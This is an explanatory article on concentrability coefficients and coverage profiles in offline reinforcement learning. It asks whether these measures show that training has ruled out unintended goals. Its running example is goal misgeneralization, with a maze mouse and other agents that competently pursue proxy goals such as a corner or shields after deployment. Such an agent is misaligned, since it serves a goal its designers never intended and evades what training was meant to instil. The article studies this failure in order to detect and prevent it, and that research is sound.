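# Coverage and concentrability coefficients as measures of how well training rules out unintended goals

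## What does it mean for training to cover the situations an agent will meet?

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, a concentrability coefficient measures how well a body of training data covers the situations that a given way of behaving leads to. Theorists use these coefficients to work out how much data an algorithm needs to find a good way of behaving. The coefficients might also measure how far the variety of situations in training rules out goals that the designer never intended.

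A simulated mouse trains on a long series of mazes with different walls, and earns a reward of 1 when it reaches a piece of cheese. In almost all of the mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner. The intended goal, "go to the cheese", and an unintended one, "go to the corner", then fit the rewards about equally well. A mouse that always heads for the corner finds the cheese in nearly every training maze, and the few mazes where it fails hardly lower its average reward. If the cheese can be anywhere after training, the same mouse still runs efficiently to the corner, where there is usually no cheese.

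This maze comes from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) and is a variant of one in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). Langosco, Koch and colleagues kept the cheese in the upper right corner throughout training, and the trained agent still ran to that corner after they moved the cheese. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, meaning a reward that favours nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations but very different behaviour in some new ones.

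Suppose the designer knows how often each kind of maze comes up in training and how often it will come up in deployment (use after training). Can the designer compute one number from these two distributions that shows training has ruled out "go to the corner"? The obvious candidate is how often a situation occurs in deployment divided by how often it occurs in training. Whether this ratio is enough depends on exactly what it compares, and explaining that requires some definitions.

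### Policies, returns and occupancy

Reinforcement learning models a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states and a set of actions. At each time step the agent picks an action. The reward and the probability of each possible next state depend only on the current state and that action. In the maze, the state consists of the layout and the mouse's position, the actions are steps up, down, left and right, and the reward is 1 for the step onto the cheese and 0 for any other step. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Take the shortest path to the cheese" is one policy, and "take the shortest path to the top-left corner" is another.

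The return of a policy is the total reward that it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, write the return of a policy π as

J(π) = E_π[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … ],

where r_t is the reward at step t and E_π stands for the average over the runs that π produces. Without discounting, a mouse that wandered about before eating would score as well as one that went straight to the cheese.

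A smaller maze makes the arithmetic easy. Let it be a corridor of five squares, with the mouse starting on the middle one and the left end playing the part of the corner, and let γ be 0.9. When the cheese is at the right end, the cheese-seeking policy reaches it on the second step and has a return of 0.9. The corner-seeking policy walks left and has a return of 0. Regret is the return of the best policy minus the return of the policy in question, so the cheese-seeker has a regret of 0 and the corner-seeker a regret of 0.9. When the cheese is at the left end, both policies take the same two steps and neither has any regret. (The word has another common sense. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, uses it for the loss that an agent accumulates while it is still learning, which is a different quantity from the shortfall of a finished policy.)

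The occupancy measure of a policy, d^π, records where the policy spends its time. For each state s and action a,

d^π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a),

where the factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to 1. With the cheese at the right end of the corridor, the cheese-seeker's occupancy measure puts 0.1 on "step right from square 3" and 0.09 on "step right from square 4". The remaining 0.81 falls on a finished state in which nothing more happens. The corner-seeker's puts 0.1 on "step left from square 3", 0.09 on "step left from square 2", and 0.81 on waiting in the corner. The two measures have no entry in common.

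Occupancy matters because it determines a policy's return, which is the sum of occupancy times reward over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. For the cheese-seeker, this gives 0.09 × 1 / 0.1 = 0.9, as before. Evaluating a policy therefore requires information about the states and actions where its occupancy measure is large, but not about the rest.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In online reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trying actions and seeing what follows. This is easy in a simulator, but it can do harm when the environment includes patients, students or customers, whom nobody can simulate accurately. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline version as learning the best possible policy from a static dataset of recorded steps, such as the treatment histories of past patients, with no chance to collect more.

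A better policy must act differently from the recorded behavior, so the algorithm has to estimate what would have happened if that policy had been followed. If all the records come from a mouse that walked left in the corridor, they contain nothing about the squares on the right, and no algorithm can make up for that. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats such missing data as a trivial failure, since an adversary who picks the data can always cause it.

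Less trivial failures occur when the data are good but come from the wrong states. Levine and colleagues give an example from imitation learning. Suppose the records label the best action in every state they contain, and a policy trained on them errs with probability ε in states like those. Over an episode of H steps, the expected number of mistakes can still grow as H²ε, because one mistake may lead the policy into states missing from the records, where it makes more mistakes. If the learner can get labels for the states it visits, the number grows only as Hε. Ignoring constants, with 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 10 mistakes in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

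So the data have to cover the policy, but "cover" can mean quite different things. Jiang and Xie give an example with a single state and two actions, both of which lead back to the same state. The data come from choosing between the actions at random, and the task is to estimate the return of the policy that always takes the first. One simple method, importance sampling, reweights whole recorded sequences. Over 20 steps, only about one sequence in a million consists entirely of first actions, so the method needs on the order of a million sequences. Yet a few dozen steps are enough to show what each action does, because the policy takes the first action only twice as often as it appears in the data. A theory therefore needs a precise definition of coverage to determine whether this problem is easy or practically impossible.

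Coverage conditions also differ in which policies the data must cover. An older condition required the data to cover every policy. Che (2025) explains in *A Tutorial* that this can take an enormous amount of data in a game such as Go, where almost every position comes up under some policy. In 2020, Levine and colleagues still described the formal definition of adequate data as an open problem. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) used a weaker condition, which requires the data to cover only one good policy.

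### From one maze to a distribution over mazes

The corridor is one decision process, but the mouse trains on thousands. The usual way to describe this is a contextual Markov decision process. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) divides each state into an ordinary state, such as the mouse's position, and a context, which is drawn at random at the start of an episode and then stays fixed. Here the context is the maze, including its walls and cheese. Some papers call it a level, but "environment" is the plainest word. Training and deployment each have their own distribution over environments.

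With the environment c included in the state, the occupancy measure splits into two factors:

d^π(c,s,a) = p(c) · d^π_c(s,a).

The first factor is the probability of the environment, and the second is the policy's occupancy measure inside it. The mouse's choices affect only the second, so a theory of fixed datasets is relevant even to agents that train online. Steier contrasts an online agent, which creates its own coverage, with an offline learner, which inherits it. An agent in simulated mazes does both. It can explore every square of the mazes it gets, but it inherits the mix of mazes from the designer. If the cheese is always in the corner, exploring won't produce a maze with the cheese elsewhere.

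Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can observe which environment it is in, so one policy can be optimal in all of them, and any policy's regret over a distribution is the average of its regrets in the individual environments. If one training corridor in a hundred has the cheese at the right end, the corner-seeker's average regret in training is 0.009, small enough that an imperfect training process might not eliminate it. If half the corridors in deployment have the cheese at the right end, its average regret rises to 0.45.

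*Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes itself as the first theoretical study of how offline learning generalizes to unseen environments. It appeared about two decades after the early work on learning from fixed batches of data.

### Competence in the service of the wrong goal

The corner-seeking mouse is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the term with an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The reward was correct throughout, unlike in reward misspecification, where the designer rewards the wrong thing and the agent scores well by doing it.

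Pursuing an unintended goal also differs from incompetence. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided obstacles as it followed the bot, and collected negative reward, so it did worse than if it had stood still. Because this second failure isn't caused by a lack of capability, making the agent more capable may not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent with a better model of the world, but a biased idea of what is rewarding, plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

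In these definitions, a "goal" describes behaviour. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to an agent if its behaviour amounts to performing that task well, whether or not anything inside the network represents the goal. Langosco and colleagues use a similar idea to calculate, for a small grid, whether a path was more likely produced by a goal-seeker or by an arbitrary fixed rule. The goal-seeking explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for a path to the place where the goal used to be, and about 0.07 for a path on which the agent got stuck after its starting point changed. The calculation needs a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and it soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

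The definitions differ slightly, because Shah and colleagues also require that the agent still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. By that standard, a mouse that ran to the corner because it could no longer find its way to cheese anywhere else would count as incompetent.

### Learnable, identifiable, learned

Three questions about the mouse are easy to confuse, and a coefficient that is enough to answer one may be irrelevant to the others.

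Concentrability coefficients are used to determine whether an algorithm can learn a good policy from the data, where "good" is judged only by return. With enough data and enough coverage, the learned policy has small regret, but it may still pursue an unintended goal. If the cheese stays in the corner after training, the corner-seeking policy has no regret, so it passes this test.

One test of coverage is whether the training data identify the goal. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call training ambiguous between two goals if both have exactly the same optimal policies under every training distribution. They prove that if the second goal leads to very poor results elsewhere, a method that can return any agent that is optimal in training can return one that pursues the second goal after training. Maze training is ambiguous between seeking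 the cheese and seeking the corner if the cheese is always in the corner, but not if it is elsewhere one time in a hundred, because the corner-seeking policy is then no longer exactly optimal, however little reward it loses.

A network may not pursue the intended goal even when its training data identify that goal. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters in a grid that also contained protective shields. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, and it then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training had rewarded the agent for collecting apples but never for collecting shields, so the data contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

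The order of training also matters. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one each agent went for. The choices were fairly consistent, in that scores fitted to some pairs of objects predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape tended to influence the choice more than colour did, and preferences from the first stage persisted through the second. When the two goals shared a feature, swapping the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Both orders use the same two sets of mazes, so a coefficient computed only from the overall mix of training environments is the same for both, even when the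 resulting agents pursue different objects. These are toy agents, and larger systems may be less sensitive to order.

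## How do concentrability coefficients measure coverage?

A concentrability coefficient is the largest factor by which a policy visits any state and action more often than the training data contain it. Let μ be the data distribution, so that μ(s,a) is the probability that a recorded step consists of action a in state s. For a policy π, *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* defines the coefficient C^π as the smallest number that satisfies

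d^π(s,a) / μ(s,a) ≤ C^π for every state s and action a.

A step that the policy never takes and the data don't contain counts as 0. If the policy takes a step that the data don't contain, the coefficient is infinite. The coefficient is at least 1, because both distributions sum to 1. It equals 1 only if the data match the policy's occupancy measure, as happens when an expert who follows the policy supplies all the records.

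Single-policy concentrability, written C*, is the coefficient of one target policy, usually the optimal one. All-policy concentrability, written C_all, is the largest coefficient of any policy in a class. If every state and action has a probability of at least μ_min in the data, neither coefficient can exceed 1/μ_min, since no policy can spend more than all of its time on one entry. Below that ceiling, the two can be very far apart, as in this example with only four combinations of state and action:

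| Entry | Data | Optimal policy | Ratio | Another policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.14 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 90 |

The optimal policy has a coefficient of 0.80/0.70, or about 1.14. It never uses the last two entries, so their rarity in the data doesn't affect C*. The other policy spends 90% of its time on an entry that makes up 1% of the data, so its coefficient is 90. For any class that contains this policy, C_all is at least 90 and can't exceed 100. The optimal policy depends on the goal, so the same data can have a small C* for one goal and a large one for another.

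### From errors in the data to errors under the policy

The coefficient is useful because it converts an average over the data into an average over the policy's own visits. Let ξ(s,a) be an error that is never negative. Then

E_{d^π}[ξ] = Σ d^π(s,a) ξ(s,a) = Σ [d^π(s,a)/μ(s,a)] μ(s,a) ξ(s,a) ≤ C^π Σ μ(s,a) ξ(s,a) = C^π E_μ[ξ].

The middle step multiplies and divides by μ, and the inequality replaces every ratio with the largest one. An algorithm can reduce its average error on the data, and the coefficient then limits its average error under a policy that nobody has run. The inequality holds for any nonnegative quantity, including regret.

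Suppose the error is 1 on entry 4 of the table and 0 on every other entry. The average error is then 0.01 in the data, 0 under the optimal policy, and 0.9 under the second policy, which is exactly 90 times the average in the data. If the error were instead 0.01 on every entry, it would average 0.01 under every policy, whatever the coefficients. The coefficient therefore describes the worst case, in which the errors are on the entries the policy visits most often relative to the data.

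The inequality can fail if errors can be negative, because positive and negative errors may cancel in the data but not elsewhere. For example, errors of +1 on entry 2 and −2/7 on entry 1 average zero in the data but about −0.03 under the optimal policy. Theorists therefore apply the inequality to absolute or squared errors.

The most important error in this theory is the Bellman error. Suppose an algorithm has estimated, for each state and action, the return from taking that action and then following π. If the estimates are correct, each one equals the immediate reward plus γ times the average estimate for the next step. The Bellman error is the difference between an estimate and that sum. Jiang and Xie show that the error in the policy's estimated return is exactly the average Bellman error under d^π, divided by 1 − γ.

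In the five-square corridor with the cheese at the right end and γ = 0.9, the last step onto the cheese is worth 1. If the algorithm estimates it at 0.8, and the step before it at a consistent 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, the only Bellman error on the cheese-seeker's path is −0.2 on the last step, where the policy has an occupancy of 0.09. The formula gives an error of 0.09 × (−0.2) / 0.1 = −0.18, which is the difference between the estimated return of 0.72 and the true return of 0.9. If that step makes up 1% of the data, the ratio of the policy's occupancy to the data there is 9, and the mistake adds 0.002 to the average absolute Bellman error in the data but 0.018 under the policy.

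Algorithms usually fit their estimates by least squares, so what they control is the average squared error. Applied to squares, the inequality gives

|estimated return − true return| ≤ √C^π / (1 − γ) × √E_μ[(Bellman error)²].

Under suitable assumptions about the functions the algorithm can fit, the average squared error is inversely proportional to the number of recorded steps. The number of steps this bound requires for a given accuracy is therefore proportional to C^π, so the second policy in the table would need almost 80 times as much data as the optimal one.

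### How the definition developed

Early bounds for approximate reinforcement learning depended on the largest error in any state. In *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, Munos (2003) objected that such bounds had little practical use, because methods such as linear regression minimize an average squared error and may still be far off in a few states. Munos gave bounds based on average error instead, and extended the approach to another family of algorithms in 2007. These bounds must specify the distribution over which the error is averaged, and they need a factor for converting between distributions.

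*Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (Munos and Szepesvári, 2008) uses the word "concentrability" in its analysis of learning in infinite state spaces. Its bounds depend on the "discounted-average concentrability of the future-state distributions". Munos and Szepesvári assume that the algorithm can draw samples from a model of the environment, so this part of the theory did not begin with fixed datasets.

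*On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) points out that Kakade and Langford had already proposed an algorithm in 2002 whose guarantee involves only the mismatch with the optimal policy's visits. This coefficient is arguably better because an expert might well know roughly where a good policy goes, but nobody can list where every policy goes.

Scherrer (2014), in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, put the variants in order. These coefficients compare distributions over states, without the actions. Most of them start from a per-step ratio, which compares where the agent could be after exactly i steps with the data. From worst to best, the main ones are:

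| Coefficient | Policies that the data must cover | Treatment of time |
|---|---|---|
| C^(2,1,0) | Every sequence of policies | Discounted average of per-step ratios, with extra weight on later steps |
| C^(1,0) | Every sequence of policies | Discounted average of per-step ratios |
| C^(1)_π* | The optimal policy | Discounted average of per-step ratios |
| C_π* | The optimal policy | One ratio for the whole occupancy measure |

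In this ordering, one coefficient is better than another if it is finite whenever the other is, and also finite in some decision process where the other is infinite. The first coefficient in the table is the worst, and the 2007 bound by Munos involves it. The last is the state-only version of C*.

The difference between the last two rows can be infinite. Scherrer's example is an endless corridor in which the optimal policy always moves from square i to square i + 1. If the data have exactly this policy's occupancy measure, square i has probability (1 − γ)γ^i and the ratio for the whole occupancy measure is 1. After i steps the policy is certain to be on square i, so the per-step ratio is 1/[(1 − γ)γ^i]. The discounted average multiplies this by (1 − γ)γ^i, so every term equals 1 and the sum over all steps is infinite, even though the data match the optimal policy exactly. Xie and Jiang (2020),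 in _Q* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning_, also drop the per-step ratios, and consider this a much more important improvement than their other change, which replaces the maximum ratio with an average.

An algorithm whose guarantee depends on a better coefficient can require more computation. Standard approximate policy iteration repeatedly estimates the value of the current policy and switches to the policy that looks best under that estimate. Its guarantees involve only the two worst coefficients. Kakade and Langford's algorithm moves a small distance towards the new policy each time and has a guarantee in terms of C_π*, but in one of Scherrer's trials, with 100 states, it ran for several million iterations before it stopped. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents algorithms that reduce the coefficient further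 by looking several steps ahead when they improve a policy.

Scherrer also compared faster variants of these algorithms on about 800 randomly generated decision processes with 50 to 200 states. Standard approximate policy iteration varied the most and tended to do worst, in line with its weaker guarantee. The differences between the algorithms mostly disappeared when the transitions were very random. The theory predicts this too, because random transitions spread every policy over many states, which makes all the coefficients finite.

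### Whole trajectories or single steps

The size of the ratio depends on what it compares. In Jiang and Xie's example with one state and two actions, the policy takes the first action with probability 1 and the data contain it with probability 0.5, so the ratio over states and actions is 2, however long the episode is. A ratio over whole trajectories picks up a factor of 2 at every step:

Pr_π(trajectory) / Pr_data(trajectory) = (1/0.5)^H = 2^H.

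At H = 20 this is 1,048,576, which is why importance sampling needs about a million sequences there. Each additional step doubles that number.

Trajectory ratios stay small if the new policy is very close to the one that produced the data. If no action becomes more than 1 + 1/H times as likely, then for H = 20 steps the ratio is at most 1.05^20, or about 2.7. That limit allows small adjustments to an existing policy but not replacing it.

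Comparing single steps is enough because, in a Markov decision process, a recorded step is equally informative no matter how the agent reached it. An algorithm can therefore combine evidence from many trajectories, even if none resembles one the target policy would produce. If the records leave out part of the state, single steps are no longer enough, because two steps that look identical may lead to different results. Importance sampling still applies in that case because it doesn't use states.

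This is why the mouse's state has to include the maze. If a mouse explored the whole corridor with the cheese always at the left end, and the records contained only its positions and moves, the coefficient could be small for every policy. If the state also included the maze, every policy's coefficient would be infinite for a deployment that had corridors with the cheese at the right end.

### Averaging the ratio

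The maximum ratio can depend on a single entry that the policy rarely visits. Take a third policy for the table of four entries, with occupancies of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05. It matches the data exactly on the first two entries, but its coefficient is 5 because of the last one, where it spends a twentieth of its time. A softer measure is the average of the squared ratio over the data:

E_μ[(d^π/μ)²] = Σ d^π(s,a)² / μ(s,a).

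For the third policy, this mean-square ratio is only about 1.18, compared with 1.11 for the optimal policy and 81 for the badly covered policy, whose coefficient is 90. Subtracting 1 from the ratio gives the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The mean-square ratio never exceeds C^π, because it equals the average of the plain ratio over the policy's own visits, and C^π is the maximum of that ratio.

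By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_{d^π}[ξ] ≤ √E_μ[(d^π/μ)²] × √E_μ[ξ²].

If the root-mean-square error in the data is 0.1, this limits the third policy's average error to 0.11, compared with 0.22 using the maximum ratio. But the softer measure doesn't limit the policy's average squared error, so it offers less protection against a few large mistakes. *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, 2010) had already derived performance bounds that depend on an expected squared ratio.

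A coefficient can be smaller still if the errors can take only certain forms. Jiang and Xie consider estimates that are linear in a list of features, such as the mouse's distance from the cheese. The data then need to vary in the same feature directions as the states the policy visits, but they don't need to contain those states. Such a coefficient can be finite even when the maximum ratio is infinite, but it's only as trustworthy as the assumption that the features are the right ones.

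### The coverage profile

If the policy takes even one step in a million that the data lack, both the maximum ratio and the mean-square ratio are infinite. A coverage profile instead gives the share of behaviour that is poorly covered. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define it for language models, which produce a response y to a prompt x:

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = Pr[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ], with y drawn from π.

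Here π is a target distribution, usually that of the training text, and π̂ is the trained model. The coverage profile is the probability that a response drawn from the target is one the model produces at least N times less often than the target does. It measures how well a model covers its data or a task, whereas coverage in offline reinforcement learning refers to how well a dataset covers a policy.

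The same formula works with d^π as the target and μ in place of the model. For the third policy above, the profile is 0.05 at every N from 2 to 5 and 0 for larger N. For the policy with a coefficient of 90, it is 0.9 up to N = 90. The maximum ratio is therefore the point beyond which the profile is zero.

A version of the change-of-measure inequality still holds if the error is always between 0 and 1:

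E_{d^π}[ξ] ≤ N · E_μ[ξ] + Cov_N.

Entries with a ratio below N satisfy the old inequality with N as the coefficient, and the other entries contribute at most their total probability. If a policy spends 1% of its time on steps missing from the data, its maximum ratio is infinite, but those steps add only 0.01 to this bound. This is reassuring about average performance but less so about proxy goals, which may differ from the intended goal only in that 1%.

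Chen and colleagues chose this definition because of best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates N responses and a reward function picks the best. If the target produces a response N times as often as the model does, the model needs roughly N times as many attempts to produce it. They prove that if Cov_M is at most one half, 2M·log(1/ε) samples are enough to bring the expected reward within Cov_M + ε of the target's. For M = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is 93 samples.

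A converse also holds. For any model and target, some reward function makes best-of-N fall short by at least half of Cov_2N. The proof uses one that rewards only the responses the model covers worst. Best-of-N therefore needs good coverage to work for every possible reward function, although a particular one may require much less.

A model that covers the training text well can still cover the task badly if the text itself does. If one in ten responses in the text is correct, and the model's profile relative to the text is ε at N/10, then the shortfall on the task is about 10ε. The model therefore has to match the text more closely when correct responses are rarer in it.

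### Why KL divergence can mislead

The usual measure of how far a model is from its training distribution is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π̂) over responses from π. The coverage profile describes the upper tail of the same quantity. A small average limits the tail, and Chen and colleagues prove that

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e) for N greater than e ≈ 2.72.

If the KL divergence is 1, at most about 28% of the target's responses can be underrepresented a hundredfold. This bound is nearly exact for some pairs of distributions but is often far too high. It implies that the number of samples needed for a shortfall of ε could be around exp(KL/ε). The KL divergence of a whole response generally grows with its length, so long responses would seem to need an impractical number of samples.

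Chen and colleagues compared the two measures by training small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find paths through graphs. Each graph had eight intermediate layers of four numbered nodes. Two of these layers offered a choice between an even and an odd node, so four paths were valid, but the training data included only one of them for each graph. In 90% of the graphs, that path used even nodes in even-numbered layers and odd nodes in odd-numbered layers. In the other 10%, it did the opposite. The prompt contained enough information to tell the two kinds of graph apart, but the calculation was too hard for the model to learn.

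During fine-tuning on this mixture, the KL divergence fell steadily. Coverage improved at first and then got worse, because the model fitted the common rule more closely and the rare one less closely. For small N, the two measures predicted best-of-N success about equally well, but for large N the coverage profile was the better predictor. The checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence was not the best one for best-of-N sampling. This shows that average loss can fall while performance on a rare part of the training data gets worse. Chen and colleagues built the task to bring out this conflict, so it doesn't indicate how often KL divergence is misleading in practice.

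A second experiment varied the number of intermediate layers from 8 to 24. About 94% of the graphs had only one valid path, and the rest included choices the model could not learn to predict. After training, the KL divergence was roughly proportional to path length, while the coverage profile hardly depended on it. A small unlearnable part of the data can thus account for most of the KL divergence, and its contribution grows with path length, but its share of the probability stays the same.

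For a simpler case, suppose a biased coin has a small probability p of landing heads, and n recorded flips contain no heads. The best-fitting model gives heads a probability of zero, so its KL divergence from the truth is infinite. Its coverage profile is only p, because heads is the only outcome it misses. Seeing no heads in n flips is likely only if p is not much larger than 1/n. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the best-fitting model in a class that contains the true distribution. Their bound on the coverage profile shrinks as the amount of data grows and does not depend explicitly on response length.

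A model trained in practice may have worse coverage than the best-fitting model. For a simplified class of language models, Chen and colleagues prove that a single pass of ordinary stochastic gradient descent can lead to coverage that worsens as sequences get longer. Rescaling the gradients by their size removes this dependence on length.

### Can anyone compute the profile?

Chen and colleagues stress that, in general, one can't estimate either the coverage profile or the KL divergence. Both depend on the probability that the true distribution gives to each response, which a sample of text doesn't show. An exception is distillation, where one model learns from another and the teacher's probabilities are available. For KL, developers can also use the cross-entropy loss as a substitute, since they can measure it on a sample and it is never smaller than the KL divergence.

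To select a model for coverage, Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between candidates. Each model is compared with every rival by counting the responses in the data to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability. The winner is the model whose highest count against any rival is lowest. In the graph task, checkpoints chosen this way had better best-of-N success than those chosen for the lowest KL divergence. The tournament requires only the candidates' probabilities and a sample of data, but its guarantee is relative to the best candidate, so if all the candidates have poor coverage, the winner may too.

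## What can be learned when the data cover every policy?

Data that cover every policy contain enough information to find a nearly optimal one, but an algorithm may need an impractical number of records to find it. That number also depends on which functions the algorithm can represent and on what else the data contain. Both effects are easiest to see in fitted Q-iteration, a standard algorithm for learning from a fixed dataset.

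### Fitted Q-iteration step by step

The algorithm estimates the optimal value function, Q*(s,a), which is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that knows Q* only has to pick the action with the highest value in each state. The Bellman backup T turns any estimate f into a new one,

(Tf)(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[max over a′ of f(s′,a′)],

where R is the reward and s′ is the next state. Q* is the only function that T leaves unchanged. The algorithm doesn't know the probabilities of the next states, so it approximates the backup by regression:

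1. Start with any function f_0 from a class F of candidates, such as the functions that a certain neural network can represent.
2. For each recorded step from s to s′ with reward r, compute the target r + γ max f_{k−1}(s′,a′).
3. Let f_k be the function in F with the smallest average squared distance from the targets.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then output the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimate in each state.

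Suppose the five-square corridor has the cheese at the right end, γ = 0.9, F contains every function, and f_0 is zero. After one round, the estimate is 1 for the step onto the cheese and 0 for everything else. After two rounds, the estimate for the step right from the middle square has its correct value of 0.9. Each further round extends the correct values by one square.

Chen and Jiang point out in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* that the deep-learning algorithm DQN approximates fitted Q-iteration if it runs on a fixed dataset and updates its targets slowly. The theory is therefore relevant to methods in use, although it leaves out much of what happens in a neural network.

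### Where coverage enters the error bound

For any estimate f with greedy policy π_f, Jiang and Xie derive the bound

J(π*) − J(π_f) ≤ ( E_{d^π*}[Tf − f] + E_{d^π_f}[f − Tf] ) / (1 − γ),

where π* is the optimal policy. The average under π* is large if the algorithm underestimates the steps of the optimal policy. The average under π_f is large if it overestimates the steps that its own policy takes. To control both, the data have to cover both policies.

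Covering the optimal policy is a natural requirement, but nobody knows in advance which policy the algorithm will learn, since that depends on random errors in the data. Greedy choice also favours actions with overestimated values, and large errors are most likely where records are few. In the earlier table with four entries, an overestimate on the entry that makes up 1% of the data could attract a policy that spends 90% of its time there. The standard analysis therefore requires coverage of every policy that the algorithm might output. (Algorithms that avoid poorly covered actions can manage with less.)

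Chen and Jiang prove that fitted Q-iteration comes within a fraction ε of the largest possible return, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of records is of the order

n = C ln(|F|/δ) / (ε² (1 − γ)⁴),

where |F| is the number of functions in the class. Their C is the largest per-step ratio of any policy, so it is never smaller than C_all. Halving ε takes four times as many records, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 takes 10,000 times as many. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so the guarantee could apply to problems with far more states than records.

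However, C can be enormous. If an episode branches in two at each of 20 steps and never returns to an earlier state, there are about a million paths, and each is the path of some policy. Any data distribution must divide its probability among them, so C is at least a million. Chen and Jiang show that no algorithm can avoid this by choosing its own data distribution. They also show that C can be small when an agent sees high-dimensional images that come from a few hidden states. In that case, some data distribution has a C no larger than the number of hidden states times the number of actions, regardless of how many different images there are.

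Coverage of every policy remains a common assumption. Kausthubh and Bharadwaj (2025), in *Generalisation in Multi-Task Offline Q-Learning*, use it to analyse fitted Q-iteration on several tasks that share features but have separate weights. For T tasks with n records each, their bound on the squared fitting error depends on

log(|Φ| |Ψ|^T) / (nT) = log|Φ| / (nT) + log|Ψ| / n,

where Φ contains the candidate features and Ψ the candidate weights. Pooling tasks thus makes the features cheaper to learn but not the weights. Kausthubh and Bharadwaj also bound the error at each step of an episode by √(2C) times the error at the next step, plus a new fitting error. With C = 2, this factor alone would multiply an error by about a million over 20 steps. Jiang and Xie avoid such growth by adding up the fitting errors and converting each one from the data to the policy only once. The polynomial bound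 that Kausthubh and Bharadwaj state for whole episodes needs an argument of this kind.

### Realizability and Bellman completeness

These guarantees also depend on the function class F. Realizability means F contains Q*. Bellman completeness means F contains the Bellman backup Tf for every f in F.

Realizability is enough in ordinary prediction problems because the target stays the same, but in fitted Q-iteration the target changes every round. If F doesn't contain the backup of the last estimate, the regression can only approximate it, and the next round's targets are computed from that approximation.

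The errors can grow without limit. Suppose state A leads to state B, B leads back to itself, and neither gives any reward, so both have a true value of 0. Let F contain only functions that give B twice the value of A, namely θ for A and 2θ for B. This class contains the true function, with θ = 0. Let half the records come from each state, so that no ratio exceeds 2. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1.8θ in both states, and the best-fitting function has

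θ′ = (1.8θ + 2 × 1.8θ) / 5 = 1.08θ.

The estimate grows by 8% each round, or more than 2,000-fold in 100 rounds, even with unlimited data. Jiang and Xie trace examples of this kind of failure to a 1996 paper by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, and note that training also often diverges in deep reinforcement learning.

Completeness is a stronger condition than realizability. A finite class that is complete must contain Q*, because repeated backups converge to it, but a class can contain Q* without being complete. In the corridor, the class whose only member is Q* is complete. Adding the function that is zero everywhere breaks completeness, because the backup of zero is the reward function, which isn't in the class. Restoring completeness takes four more functions, one for each intermediate step as repeated backups turn zero into Q*. Because adding functions to a class can break completeness even though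 it preserves realizability, switching to a bigger network isn't always safe.

Chen and Jiang show that if F contains all functions that give a single value to each group of states, it is complete only if the states in a group have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to every other group. To choose such groups, the designer needs to know a good deal about how the environment works.

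An algorithm could instead look for the function in F with the smallest Bellman error. But each record contains only one of the possible next states, so the squared difference between an estimate and its target includes the randomness of the next state as well as the Bellman error. Correcting for this requires a second function class that contains the backups, which is another form of completeness.

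When transitions are deterministic, this randomness disappears, and realizability and coverage are enough. The mouse's mazes are an example if the layout is part of the state and the mouse's moves always succeed.

### A coefficient of 16 is not enough

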